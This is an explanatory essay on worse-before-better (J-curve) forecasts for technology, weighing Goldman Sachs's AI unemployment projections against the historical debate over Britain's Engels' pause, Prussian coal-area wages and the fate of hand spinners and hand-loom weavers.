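# Forecasts that a new technology will make things worse before it makes them better, and what they imply for AI

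## What a worse-before-better forecast claims

A worse-before-better forecast is a prediction that some outcome will fall below a stated baseline and later rise above it. Economists call this path a J-curve because its graph resembles the letter J, with a dip followed by a larger rise. The baseline is either the outcome's earlier level or the path it would have followed without the change. The turning point is the date when the outcome starts to improve.

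History lends some support to forecasts that a new technology will make things worse before it makes them better. Steam power, electricity and computers all eventually raised output per worker, but the gains were slow to arrive, and some of the people harmed never shared in them. Forecasters now expect something similar from AI, but they disagree widely about what will get worse. Some expect the unemployment rate to rise by half a percentage point, while others expect a dystopia lasting fifteen years.

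### The J-curve in trade

Trade economists were already using the name in the early 1970s. When a country devalues its currency, its exports become cheaper abroad and its imports more expensive at home, so its trade balance (exports minus imports) should improve. But after Britain devalued in 1967 and the United States in 1971, each country's balance got worse at first. The usual explanation was that prices change immediately but buying habits take time to adjust. Magee (1973), in *Currency Contracts, Pass-through, and Devaluation*, agreed that the balance could get worse first but denied that it had to.

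Whether a fall in the dollar initially worsens the US trade balance depends on which currencies the existing contracts use. Suppose an American importer has agreed to pay 100 units of foreign currency for a shipment when each unit costs $1. If the dollar then falls until a unit costs $1.25, the importer's bill rises from $100 to $125 for the same goods. American exporters who fixed their prices in dollars still receive $100, so the balance worsens by $25. If the currencies of the two contracts were swapped, the exporters would receive $125 and the importer would pay $100, so the balance would immediately improve by $25.

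Magee also questioned what caused the fall in the American trade balance, from a surplus of $2.2 billion in 1970 to a deficit of $6.8 billion in 1972. The fall looks like the early stage of a textbook J-curve, but part of it would have happened anyway, because the American economy was growing faster than foreign economies, and a fast-growing economy buys more imports whether or not it has devalued.

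### What a complete forecast contains

A forecaster who predicts a J-curve therefore needs to specify the outcome, the people affected, the baseline, the depth of the dip, the turning point and its cause. Without these details, nobody can tell later whether the forecast came true.

Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) comes closer than most to a complete forecast. It forecasts that US unemployment will rise half a percentage point above its trend as AI displaces 6 to 7% of workers (3 to 14% under other assumptions). Programmers, accountants and customer service representatives are among the most exposed. New work would then bring unemployment back down, as it has before: about 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. As for timing, the bank's economists found that past bursts of technological unemployment faded after about two years.

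Those two years run from each gain in productivity, and the gains would keep arriving throughout the transition, which Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* estimates will take around ten years. Unemployment could therefore stay above trend for most of a decade even if the effect of each gain faded on schedule. A faster transition would also push unemployment higher. By the bank's rule of thumb, each 1% of productivity that technology adds temporarily raises unemployment by 0.3 percentage points, and the bank expects AI to add about 15%. If all of it came at once and the rule still held, unemployment would rise by 4.5 points.

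The outcome being measured also changes partway through the forecast. Unemployment gets worse and then only returns to trend, while productivity ends up better. The extra output need not go to the people who lost their jobs.

According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Goldman has since raised its estimate of the share of workers displaced to as much as 9%, while keeping the 15% figure. It added that firms have historically waited for recessions to automate in this way. The turning point now depends on the business cycle, whose timing nobody can predict.

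At the other extreme, Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* reports that Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, expects a dark period that starts in 2027 and lasts 12 to 15 years, with a utopia possible afterwards. His dates are specific, but he expects freedom, human connection and accountability, among other things, to suffer without saying how to measure them, what baseline to use or how far they will fall. Two people could therefore disagree in 2042 about whether he was right.

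### What can get worse

Most of the outcomes in the economic forecasts are standard quantities. The real wage is pay adjusted for prices. If pay rises by 5% and prices by 3%, the real wage rises by about 2%. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all measured inputs combined. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, hours worked by 1% and capital (machines, buildings, software) by 4%, and labour makes up 60% of costs. Combined inputs then grow by 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2%, so TFP grows by 3 − 2.2 = 0.8%. Labour productivity, measured as output per hour, grows by about 2%.

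The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. It falls when real wages grow more slowly than labour productivity, so a country can have strong productivity growth and a falling labour share in the same year.

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts steam power, electricity and computing with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers. He thinks AI is probably a general-purpose technology too.

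In the plainest sense, "worse" means that people earn less than they used to. This happened to England's hand-loom weavers when power looms took over their trade, and Kishtainy describes them working 18 hours a day for collapsing wages. In a milder sense, it means that wages stop growing. British real wages as a whole stagnated in the early 19th century while output per worker rose, a period the economic historian Robert Allen named Engels' pause. A pause like this counts as a dip only against a baseline in which wages would have grown.

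A group can fall behind others without becoming poorer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that in American data going back to 1979, people who lost a job to technology had slower real earnings growth afterwards than people who lost a job for other reasons. That comparison alone does not show whether the earnings of people displaced by technology fell.

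A benefit can also arrive late without anything getting worse first. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, because steam-powered industries had until then been a small part of the economy. A late benefit disappoints investors, but people who cite steam's slow start as proof that things get worse first are confusing delay with harm. Finally, a dip may appear only in the statistics, while real output and incomes do not fall.

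### Five ways to get a dip

The simplest mechanism is that people divert resources from producing to investing. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, who studied more than a dozen corporate improvement programmes, describe a small model of this in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001). A factory's output depends on the hours its staff spend working and on the capability of the process they use. Moving an hour from production to fixing the process lowers output today and raises the output of every later hour. In the simulation they call "working smarter", output drops, capability slowly builds, and output ends up permanently higher. They describe this pattern as "worse-before-better".

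Learning adds to the delay. Improvements to something simple, such as a machine's yield, take a few months to show, while improvements to something as complicated as product development can take several years. One engineer said that learning new tools while using them to design a product was exhausting.

Displacement works differently, because the people who bear the loss are not making an investment. Machines take over tasks, the workers who did them lose pay or jobs, and labour's share of income falls. New tasks can reverse this by creating work that did not exist before and in which people have an advantage over machines. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose models Kishtainy summarises, argue that new tasks outweighed displacement for much of the 20th century, but that many recent innovations in computing and AI have been designed to automate work instead. In their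 account, whether conditions improve depends on which technologies people choose to develop.

Institutions can lag as well. Early factories employed men, women and children for long hours in dangerous conditions, and governments lacked many of today's policy tools. In such cases, the turning point comes when people change the law or build the missing services, which may take as little as a year or as long as two generations.

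The last mechanism is mismeasurement. If a firm moves 5 of its 100 workers from making goods to redesigning the production line, recorded output falls by 5% while hours stay the same. Measured productivity therefore falls by 5%, although the redesign may be worth as much as the missing goods. Economists use the term intangible investment for spending on software, data, training and reorganisation that builds lasting value but barely appears in national accounts. Later the new line produces more goods with no recorded investment behind them, and measured productivity jumps. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues modelled this pattern formally and called it the productivity J-curve. *A calm before the AI productivity storm* (Relihan) quotes Brynjolfsson as saying that AI might be in the early part of the curve. By February 2026 he held that the rise had begun, according to *One of Stanford’s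 original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026).

Whether those who lose at first can expect to gain later depends on which mechanism the forecaster has in mind. A factory that diverts hours to improvement can expect to save more hours later, but a displaced typesetter can't count on a similar gain.

### Lasting loss and better-before-worse

An outcome can also fall and stay down, rather than recover as it does in a J-curve. According to the Goldman research that Lichtenberg describes, the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never recovered. This may not be a loss for the country if better jobs replaced the old ones, but it was a loss for clerks who expected to remain clerks.

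The outcome may also improve first and then deteriorate. Repenning and Sterman ran a companion simulation in which managers respond to a shortfall by making everyone work harder. Output rises at once because staff skip maintenance and training to spend more time on production. The process decays slowly, so the policy looks like a success for a while. Eventually the decay outweighs the extra effort and output falls. The hand-loom weavers experienced a similar reversal on a larger scale. Mechanised spinning made yarn cheap and raised their wages, but mechanised weaving then destroyed their livelihood.

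Jay Forrester, who founded system dynamics, the field of computer modelling from which this work comes, thought the conflict between short and long run was general. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), he argued that policies with quick benefits usually degrade a social system in the long run, and that policies with lasting benefits may depress it at first. He based "usually" more on his models than on a count of cases, and the models could be badly wrong. In the basic run of his world model, falling quality of life stops population growth by 2020, but the real population was still growing then and passed eight billion in 2022.

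While the outcome is falling, a J-curve and a lasting loss look the same. Repenning and Sterman found that managers often saw the early drop in output, decided that the new method did not work and abandoned it before output could recover. A manager who has read about J-curves can just as easily make the opposite mistake and defend a useless programme for years by saying the dip was expected.

### Who gets the recovery

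An income index might stand at 100 before a new technology arrives, drop to 90, stay there for ten years, and then rise by 2 a year.

| Year | Income index | Gap from 100 that year | Running total of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | −10 | −10 |
| 10 | 90 | −10 | −100 |
| 15 | 100 | 0 | −120 |
| 20 | 110 | +10 | −90 |
| 25 | 120 | +20 | −10 |
| 26 | 122 | +22 | +12 |

Income recovers to its old level in year 15. By then people have lost a total of 120 points, more than a full year's income, and the later surpluses do not make up for that loss until year 26.

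Someone who is 50 at the start and retires at 65 works through years 1 to 15. That person earns 1,380 points instead of 1,500, a loss of 8%, and never earns more than the old level in any year. A child born at the start who begins work at 20 starts on 112. If the rise continues throughout a 45-year career (a large assumption), the child's income averages 156. On that assumption, the two together earn more than they would have without the technology, but nobody has compensated the older worker for the loss.

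The baseline matters as much as the birth date. The table uses a baseline in which income would have stood still without the technology. If income would have grown by 1 point a year instead, the same income path does not catch up with the baseline until year 30, and the cumulative loss is not made up until year 56.

An average can even recover when none of the losers do. Suppose 100 workers earn 100 each, and the technology cuts the income of 20 of them to 50 without affecting the other 80. The average falls to 90 and stays there for ten years. From year 11, four of the 20 retire each year, and four newcomers who earn 100 replace them. The average then rises by 2 a year and reaches 100 in year 15, although none of the 20 ever got a raise. This is the same path as in the table up to that year.

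Only records that follow the same people over time can tell these stories apart. Unemployment figures understate the damage because some displaced workers leave the labour force and are no longer counted, as 赵 explains in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, an account of Goldman's October 2026 report. The bank's individual-level data are less comforting than its finding that technological unemployment fades in two years. Lichtenberg reports that workers who had lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations since 2025 took about a month longer to find new ones than other displaced workers, and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. In earlier waves of technology, displaced workers' earnings losses were still accumulating after ten years, though they were about half as large for younger, college-educated and urban workers as for everyone else.

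## British wages and output, 1770 to 1860

Historians have no records that track individual British workers through the Industrial Revolution the way Goldman's data track Americans, so they have mostly argued about the national average. On the main estimates, the average worker's pay bought somewhat more in 1840 than in 1780. Historians disagree about how much more, how far pay lagged behind output, and whether machinery caused the lag.

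### Allen's two phases

The best-known figures come from Allen (2009), *Engels' pause*. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46% and the average real wage by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. The earlier phase is named after Friedrich Engels, a German industrialist and socialist, who wrote in an 1845 book that English manufacturers were growing rich on their workers' misery. By Allen's dating, the pattern was changing at about the time Engels' book came out.

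His estimates of growth per year narrow the pause down further.

| Period | Output per worker | TFP | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.19% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.69% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.94% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 0.89% | 1.61% |

Before 1800, wages grew slightly faster than output per worker, though both grew slowly. Over the next thirty years, output per worker rose by about a fifth while wages did not rise. Total factor productivity grew faster than output per worker in those years because a growing workforce had less land per head and little extra capital. Wages rose again from 1830 but still lagged behind output for a while.

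The gains went to the owners of capital. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to about 50% by the middle of the 19th, while capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%. The profit rate doubled, from about 10% a year to more than 20%.

### How Allen's model produces a pause and a recovery

Allen explains both phases with one model of economic growth. It starts with a production function, a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs:

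Y = f(AL, K, T)

Y is output, L the number of workers, K capital and T land. A measures technology's effect on each worker's productivity. Raising A by 10% has the same effect on output as hiring 10% more workers, so economists call AL the number of effective workers.

In this model, capital and labour are poor substitutes for each other. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at about 0.2 in 1810 (zero would mean fixed proportions). Substitution was hard partly because every new job in a growing town needed its own housing and infrastructure, and partly because most trades had little choice of equipment. In the 1760s, for example, English and Indian weavers used similar looms, although English wages were far higher.

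The next part of the model is saving. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen has all investment come out of profits and rents:

I = (0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share) × Y

Capitalists save 19.6% of their income and landowners 13.8%. Each year, investment adds to the capital stock and 2.4% of the existing stock wears out.

Allen estimates that A, the number of effective workers each actual worker counts for, grew by 0.4% a year until 1801 and by 1.3% a year from then until 1830. In the later period the workforce also grew by about 1.3% a year, so the number of effective workers grew by about 2.6% a year. The capital stock grew by only 1.7% a year, so capital became scarce relative to effective workers. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, a 1% fall in capital per effective worker raises the profit rate by about 5% relative to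 the pay of an effective worker. Because there is 1% less capital to earn that rate, total profit rises by about 4% relative to the wage bill. The pay for each effective worker fell about as fast as A rose, so the actual worker's real wage stagnated.

Higher profits also financed the investment that later helped wages recover. Allen's saving formula, applied to his income shares for 1800 and 1840, implies that investment rose from 7.6% to 9.3% of national income. Between 1830 and 1860 the capital stock grew by about 2.9% a year, slightly faster than the number of effective workers. Once enough capital had accumulated, further gains in productivity raised wages too. Allen calls the rise in inequality "self-extinguishing", though the recovery did not depend on higher profits alone. Actual investment reached about 11% of income in the 1830s and 1840s, and he thinks railway building gave the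 1840s a boost that his model misses.

Given the historical growth of technology and the workforce, the simulated economy goes through both phases, and wages start to rise at about the time they actually did. Allen also ran two counterfactuals. Neither output per worker nor inequality rises if technical progress stays at its pre-industrial rate. If technical progress follows its historical path but the population does not grow, wages rise almost in step with output, without the pause. But population growth cannot be the whole explanation, because it was just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly.

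The match for output is weaker evidence, because Allen adjusted A until the model reproduced output. The timing of the wage increase is a better test, since he calibrated the production function with income shares from only two years, 1770 and 1860. But he derived the low elasticity of substitution, on which the mechanism depends, from those same shares. If labour's share did not fall between the two years, he would have to recalibrate the model, and the elasticity might be quite different.

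### Crafts's re-estimate

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020; journal version 2022), Crafts disputes that fall. He combined Allen's wage data with newer annual estimates of national output by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues. From 1770 to 1820, output per worker rose by 15.9% and real consumption earnings, meaning pay adjusted for the cost of living, rose by 11.6%. A gap of about four percentage points after fifty years is too small to indicate a large transfer from workers to capitalists.

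Crafts also corrected the comparison between growth in output per worker and growth in wages from 1780 to 1840. Allen's method should have given a 39% rise in output per worker, not 46%. The 12% rise in wages came from an index by the historian Charles Feinstein. With Allen's own price index, the rise is 18%.

Ending the comparison in 1820 gives too favourable a picture, though. The gap widened over the next twenty years and then nearly closed, as the estimates below show. The first three columns are indices with 1770 as 100, and the last two are labour's share of national income.

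| Year | Output per worker | Real wage, consumer prices | Real wage, output prices | Labour share, Crafts | Labour share, Allen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.0% | 56.5% |
| 1790 | 104.2 | 109.3 | 97.6 | 57.1% | 56.2% |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 59.0% | 48.3% |
| 1830 | 124.7 | 114.3 | 124.3 | 60.7% | 49.9% |
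| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 59.2% | 49.0% |
| 1850 | 154.3 | 148.9 | 165.3 | 65.3% | 47.4% |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 60.2% | 44.4% |

Both real wages divide the same money wage by a set of prices. Dividing by consumer prices shows what a worker could buy, and dividing by the prices of everything Britain produced shows what the worker cost an employer. Suppose a weaver earns 100 pence a week and makes 20 yards of cloth, which sell for 10 pence a yard. Machinery then doubles output to 40 yards, and the price of cloth falls to 5 pence a yard. The cloth is still worth 200 pence, and the weaver still earns half of that. But if the price of bread has not changed, the weaver can buy no more of it despite being twice as productive, because the gain has gone to cloth buyers through lower prices.

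Britain had many foreign customers, and the price of its exports relative to its imports fell by 44% between 1801 and 1840, largely because cotton goods became much cheaper. Workers' purchasing power could therefore stagnate even if employers did not take a larger share of income.

For labour's share, Crafts argues, the right wage is the one adjusted for output prices. With w as the money wage and p as the price of output,

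labour share = wL / pY = (w/p) / (Y/L)

Crafts starts from a labour share of 55.8% in 1800, which he takes from Allen's data. By 1860 the wage had grown by a factor of 167.1/104.2, or 1.604, and output per worker by 164.1/113.8, or 1.442. That gives an 1860 share of 55.8 × 1.604/1.442, or 62.1%, but Crafts reports 60.2%. The same calculation reproduces his shares for every decade from 1810 to 1850, so his 1860 figures probably contain an error. On either figure labour's share rises, whereas in Allen's estimates it falls to 44.4%.

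Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of prices. For 1840, Crafts puts the share at 59.2% and Allen puts it at 49.0%. Using consumer prices in Crafts's formula would lower the estimate to 51.3%, closing about three-quarters of the gap.

Allen had anticipated part of this objection by also calculating labour's share from money wages and money incomes, which needs no price index. He found a fall from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, but he used older estimates of national income. His later work supports Crafts. It uses contemporaries' tables of incomes by social class and puts labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. Crafts has the better case on the distribution of income. In Crafts's estimates, the growing share of profits came at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 21.8% of national income in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860.

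Even in Crafts's figures, where workers' share of income held steady, there was an Engels' pause in living standards. Average purchasing power rose by less than 5% between 1790 and 1830, while output per worker rose by 20%.

Crafts thinks the larger puzzle is why productivity grew so slowly. He estimates that TFP grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1800 and 1830, while Allen's estimate is 0.69%. Steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker in that period, rising to 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021), which allows for the effect of population on wages, also finds modest productivity growth of 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800 and 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. Because productivity grew so slowly, there was little new income to share in the early years of the Industrial Revolution.

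### Higher estimates of wages

The pause looks much smaller in two other wage series. Between 1780 and 1840, real earnings rose by 46.5% in the economic historian Gregory Clark's series and by 35% in the series from *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018). Crafts estimates that output per worker grew by 38% over the same years, so in both series average earnings roughly kept pace with output.

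Clark's result depends mainly on his index of consumer prices. Allen accepts that some of its components improve on Feinstein's but argues that others are worse. He argues that an index combining the best of both stays much closer to Feinstein's. Allen also put Clark's wages into his own model and still found a pause, though a weaker one.

Clark also estimates that output grew more slowly, which would make workers the main winners. He argues that property owners hid more income from the tax collector in 1801 than earlier historians had assumed, so Britain was richer at the start of the century and grew less afterwards. Allen replies that Clark inferred the hidden income from rents on newly let charity property, and that new rents exceeded average rents during the wartime inflation. Estimates made at the time put national income at £204 million to £243 million, which fits the older figure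 of £232 million. Clark's growth rate would also mean that productivity improved only in textiles, although historians have found gains in iron, canals, shipping and farming.

Another problem is that most long-run series start from daily wages, and nobody knows how many days a year people worked. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf instead used payments to workers hired by the year, and concluded that the usual method understates incomes during the Industrial Revolution.

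Allen's 2009 article came too early to answer Humphries and Weisdorf. Crafts says only that there is no good reason to prefer their wage data or Clark's, which is a weak rebuttal. In his favour, Feinstein's series already measures earnings rather than daily rates, so the criticism applies to it less directly. He also kept Allen's wages because he wanted to see whether Allen's conclusion survived when only the output data changed. This choice does not favour his own argument, because Humphries and Weisdorf's wages would put labour's share at about 70% by mid-century, even further from Allen's estimate.

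Higher annual earnings may also overstate how much people's lives improved. If a labourer earned more by working more days, some of the gain was payment for lost leisure.

### What slowed wages, and what ended the slowdown

Allen has since moved away from the capital-shortage model. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), he still describes the average real wage as flat between 1770 and 1840, but he rejects the kind of growth model he used in 2009 as inconsistent with the historical record. He now argues that factories competed with handicraft producers, so some workers gained while others, such as the hand-loom weavers, lost, and the average barely moved.

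The change matters to anyone using Britain as a precedent. In the 2009 model, wages recover without any new policy or institution, because high profits pay for the capital that eventually raises them. But if the average wage was flat because factory workers' gains offset craft workers' losses, nothing guarantees that the craft workers' wages recover.

Population growth is the main rival explanation. Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, estimated how wages and population affected each other in England from 1570 to 1850. Their equation for the years after 1760 is roughly

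wage growth = 1.65% − 1.107 × population growth

After 1760, real wages could rise only if the population grew by less than about 1.5% a year. By the same method, the limit before 1760 was only 0.4%. Faster technical progress raised the limit as population growth was speeding up, because people were marrying earlier and fewer were dying of smallpox and other epidemic diseases. In the model, without those demographic changes, real earnings would have grown by 1.15% a year between 1780 and 1840 instead of the actual 0.15%, and would have been 93% higher in 1840.

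These numbers are less precise than they look. The paper's estimates of how population affected wages are imprecise for every period, and its model leaves out any effect of population on invention. The paper describes its simulations as reference scenarios, not confident predictions. Still, the pause in wage growth also disappears from Allen's very different model when the population stops growing, so it is hard to dismiss population as a cause.

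Regional differences suggest that industry helped wages. Between 1770 and 1840, farm labourers' real wages rose by 23% in industrial Lancashire, even though the county's population grew by about 370%. In agricultural Dorset, far from the mills, their real wages fell by 25%, although the population grew by only 80%. The figures are rough because Crafts and Mills had to use a national price index for both counties, but the contrast is large.

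Other historians blame war and trade policy. Poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars raised food prices until 1815, and the Corn Laws, which were tariffs on imported grain, then kept them high until their repeal in 1846. Allen's 2009 article treats all this as incidental because his model reproduces the pause without it. This is a weak argument, because more than one explanation can fit the same pause and he had chosen the model's parameters to fit British data from those years.

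Crafts's indices give the price explanation some support for the early decades. From 1800 to 1830, wages rose by 19% against output prices but by less than 5% against consumer prices. Either expensive food or cheap exports would have that effect. The indices don't support the idea that repeal ended the pause. Between 1840 and 1850, wages rose by about 17% against consumer prices and slightly more against output prices, so consumer goods did not become cheaper relative to output. War also cannot explain why purchasing power grew by only 2.4% in the 1820s, a decade of peace.

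Population growth and expensive food probably explain much of the slow wage growth at first. It is less clear why wages later grew faster. Capital grew faster after 1830, as Allen's 2009 model requires, but so did productivity. Crafts estimates that annual growth in total factor productivity rose from 0.38% in 1800–1830 to 0.64% in 1830–1860, and faster productivity growth would have raised wages even if capital had never been scarce.

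### Coal and wages in Prussia

A national average cannot separate the effect of industry from everything else that was happening. *Industrialization and the Return to Labor* (Becker and Hornung, 2025) instead compares areas within Prussia. It uses the daily wages of labourers in 667 state forests, collected roughly every ten years from 1800 to 1879. Forest labourers moved easily between kinds of work, so the paper uses their pay as a guide to unskilled wages in each area. It compares forests near coal deposits, where industry later grew, with forests further away.

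Until the middle of the nineteenth century, living near coal made no difference to pay. Between 1850 and 1879, wages within 30 kilometres of a deposit rose by about 11% relative to wages elsewhere, and the advantage kept growing until the First World War. More than 3,000 household accounts from 1859 to 1914 suggest that low-skilled workers gained most from living near coal. The gains seem to have come from steam engines and greater demand for unskilled labour.

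Prussian industry made little use of coal before mid-century, so the early result does not show a Prussian version of Engels' pause. Wages near the coalfields rose once industrialisation accelerated, and they had not fallen relative to other areas before that. Real wages across Germany had been flat or falling slightly until then, which suggests that pay could stagnate without mechanised industry.

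The comparison shows only how coal areas did relative to other areas, so it would miss any harm that industry did to wages everywhere, for instance by undercutting craft workers in distant villages. Wages up to 1879 were also adjusted using local wood prices. Coal competes with firewood, and if wood became cheaper near the mines, real wages there would look too high.

### The argument over Engels' pause in 2025 and 2026

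Commentators on AI have revived the dispute, often in a simplified form. In Crafts's estimates, output per worker rose by only 25% in the sixty years to 1830, or less than 0.4% a year, but Fortune's *Why your boss loves AI and you hate it* (2026) says that productivity soared in the early 1800s while pay stagnated for more than fifty years.

Atkinson (2025), in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, argues that the fifty-year story is contested at best. Atkinson, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was responding to a *Washington Post* column by James Pethokoukis. Pethokoukis, usually an optimist about technology, had warned that a repeat could lead politicians to slow AI down. Atkinson is right that productivity grew slowly and that labour's share changed little. But he also cites bad harvests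 and war debts, which would help explain slow wage growth but aren't evidence that wages grew quickly. He suggests distrusting the phrase "Engels's pause" because it came from Engels, but Allen coined it.

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) makes the more careful case against using the pause as a guide to AI. The number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and unemployment generally stayed modest. The article blames war and grain tariffs for the high cost of living, and says wages grew at least as fast during the pause as in the half-century before it. That last claim depends on the dates chosen. In Crafts's series, purchasing power grew by 0.3% a year between 1790 and 1840, the same rate as between 1770 and 1800. But almost three-quarters of the increase between 1790 and 1840 came in the 1830s, and growth averaged only 0.1% a year from 1790 to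 1830.

If Allen's wage series, which Crafts also uses, is right, growth in the average British worker's purchasing power paused for about forty years. Clark's series shows a weaker pause. None of these series shows a sustained fall in the national average, so Britain is a poor precedent for a forecast that average pay will drop before it rises. It is a better precedent for a forecast that average pay will take a long time to rise, with losses in some trades and counties.

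AI may not bring a similar recovery. In *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* ("Will Engels' pause recur?"), a 2026 commentary in Caixin, Li Jia and Zhang Dandan revisit the mechanism in Allen's 2009 model. They point out that modern capital markets can raise money much faster than Victorian mill owners could, so a shortage of capital need not last for decades. But in Allen's model, more capital raised wages because machines needed workers to run them, whereas AI can also do the work itself. If companies use AI mainly to perform existing tasks more cheaply, Li and Zhang expect further investment to replace workers more than it helps them.

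## Displaced weavers, unhealthy cities and the forecasts of the time

The national average was flat, but some trades gained greatly while others were ruined. Cotton workers experienced both. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours. According to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, a larger mule to 1,000 around 1790, and power-assisted mules to 300 around 1795. Cotton grew from about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7 or 8% thirty years later.

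### The hand spinners

Before mechanization, hand spinning was probably the largest source of work outside farming. Ben Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* estimates that it employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8% of the British population. Nearly all were women, and the rest were children. Factories had completely replaced hand spinning by the 1830s. In 1851, factory spinning employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

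Cotton hand-loom weaving never employed more than about 240,000 people, a third of the number who had once spun. Yet many economists of the time believed that displaced spinners had easily found other work, because cheap yarn created a huge demand for weavers. Around 1770, the writer Arthur Young found that women could get work almost everywhere he went. But of the 1,563 parishes that answered a survey for the Poor Law Commission of 1834, 34% reported that work for women was scarce or irregular, and another 14% reported none.

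These replies do not measure the unemployment rate. Population and farming also changed in those sixty years, so the loss of spinning may not explain all of the shortage. But several parishes blamed it without being asked, and among the places that appear in both surveys, the share with spinning fell from more than 40% to zero.

### The weavers' boom and collapse

Weavers at first benefited from the same machines. Acemoglu and Johnson date the weavers' golden age to about 1780–1800. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, puts it later, in 1793–1814. He calculates weavers' pay by subtracting the cost of yarn and the manufacturer's other costs from the price of cloth. By his figures, weavers earned about as much as building labourers in the early 1790s, but two or three times as much as labourers did at the height of the boom.

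Their average weekly pay then fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Adjusted for prices, it more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Figures collected near the Lancashire town of Colne show what this meant for a family of six.

| Year | Family's weekly earnings | Hand-loom weavers in Britain | Power looms in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1813–14 | 52 shillings | 212,000 | 2,400 |
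| 1820 | 23 shillings | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| 1833 | 12 shillings | 213,000 | 100,000 |

After paying for rent and loom repairs, the family had almost 47 shillings a week left for food and clothing in 1814, but less than 8 in 1833.

The fall in weekly pay understates the weavers' loss, because they were also working longer hours. Allen assumes that a full-time weaver originally worked about 47 hours a week. Contemporaries reported that by the 1830s weavers normally worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. If both figures are right, money pay per hour fell by more than 80% between 1806 and 1830.

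The power loom is unlikely to have caused most of the collapse in weavers' wages between 1800 and 1820, though it usually gets the blame. MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a 2026 summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's article, says that wages collapsed because the power loom spread. But the table shows that almost three-quarters of the Colne family's loss came by 1820, when power looms were still scarce. A power loom of that time worked about as fast as a good hand weaver but ran for 12 to 14 hours a day. Even running six days a week, all 14,150 of them could have replaced only 21,000 to 25,000 full-time weavers, or about a tenth of the trade.

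Overcrowding in the trade is a more likely cause of the early fall in pay. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to enter, and the number of weavers rose by 30% between 1806 and 1820 while their pay was collapsing. The power loom mattered more afterwards. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two of the latest looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. Without the power loom, pay might have recovered as people left the trade.

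### How high pay helped to bring in the power loom

Allen argues that the boom itself made the power loom profitable. After allowing for stoppages, the shuttle on William Horrocks's loom of 1803 crossed 35 times a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. But the women who operated the loom worked longer hours for lower pay, and another new machine prepared the thread so that one woman and an assistant could run two looms.

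Allen calculates that at the cloth prices of 1800–1814, a power-loom factory needed looms running at 36 to 38 picks a minute to earn a normal profit. If hand weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, a piece of cloth would have sold for 249 pence instead of 279, and the factory would have needed about 64 picks a minute. Power looms did not reach that speed until around 1820. Hand weavers' high pay therefore allowed a rather poor machine to compete, and manufacturers could improve it while using it.

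He goes further and suggests that the power loom might not have been invented without the golden age. His best evidence is from Ulster, where linen weavers earned less and still worked by hand in the 1840s, although power looms needed only minor changes to weave linen. Power weaving spread there after the Famine had reduced the workforce and wages had risen. This is good evidence that wages affect when firms adopt a machine, but weaker evidence that they affect whether anyone invents it, since the power loom already existed.

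### Why the weavers stayed

By 1820 the average cotton factory worker earned about 25% more than a hand-loom weaver. Many weavers disliked mill discipline, but the mills also had few jobs for them. Factories employed only 126,000 people in 1820 and preferred women and children for weaving, because they were cheaper and easier to control. No other industry in Lancashire was growing fast enough to employ the rest.

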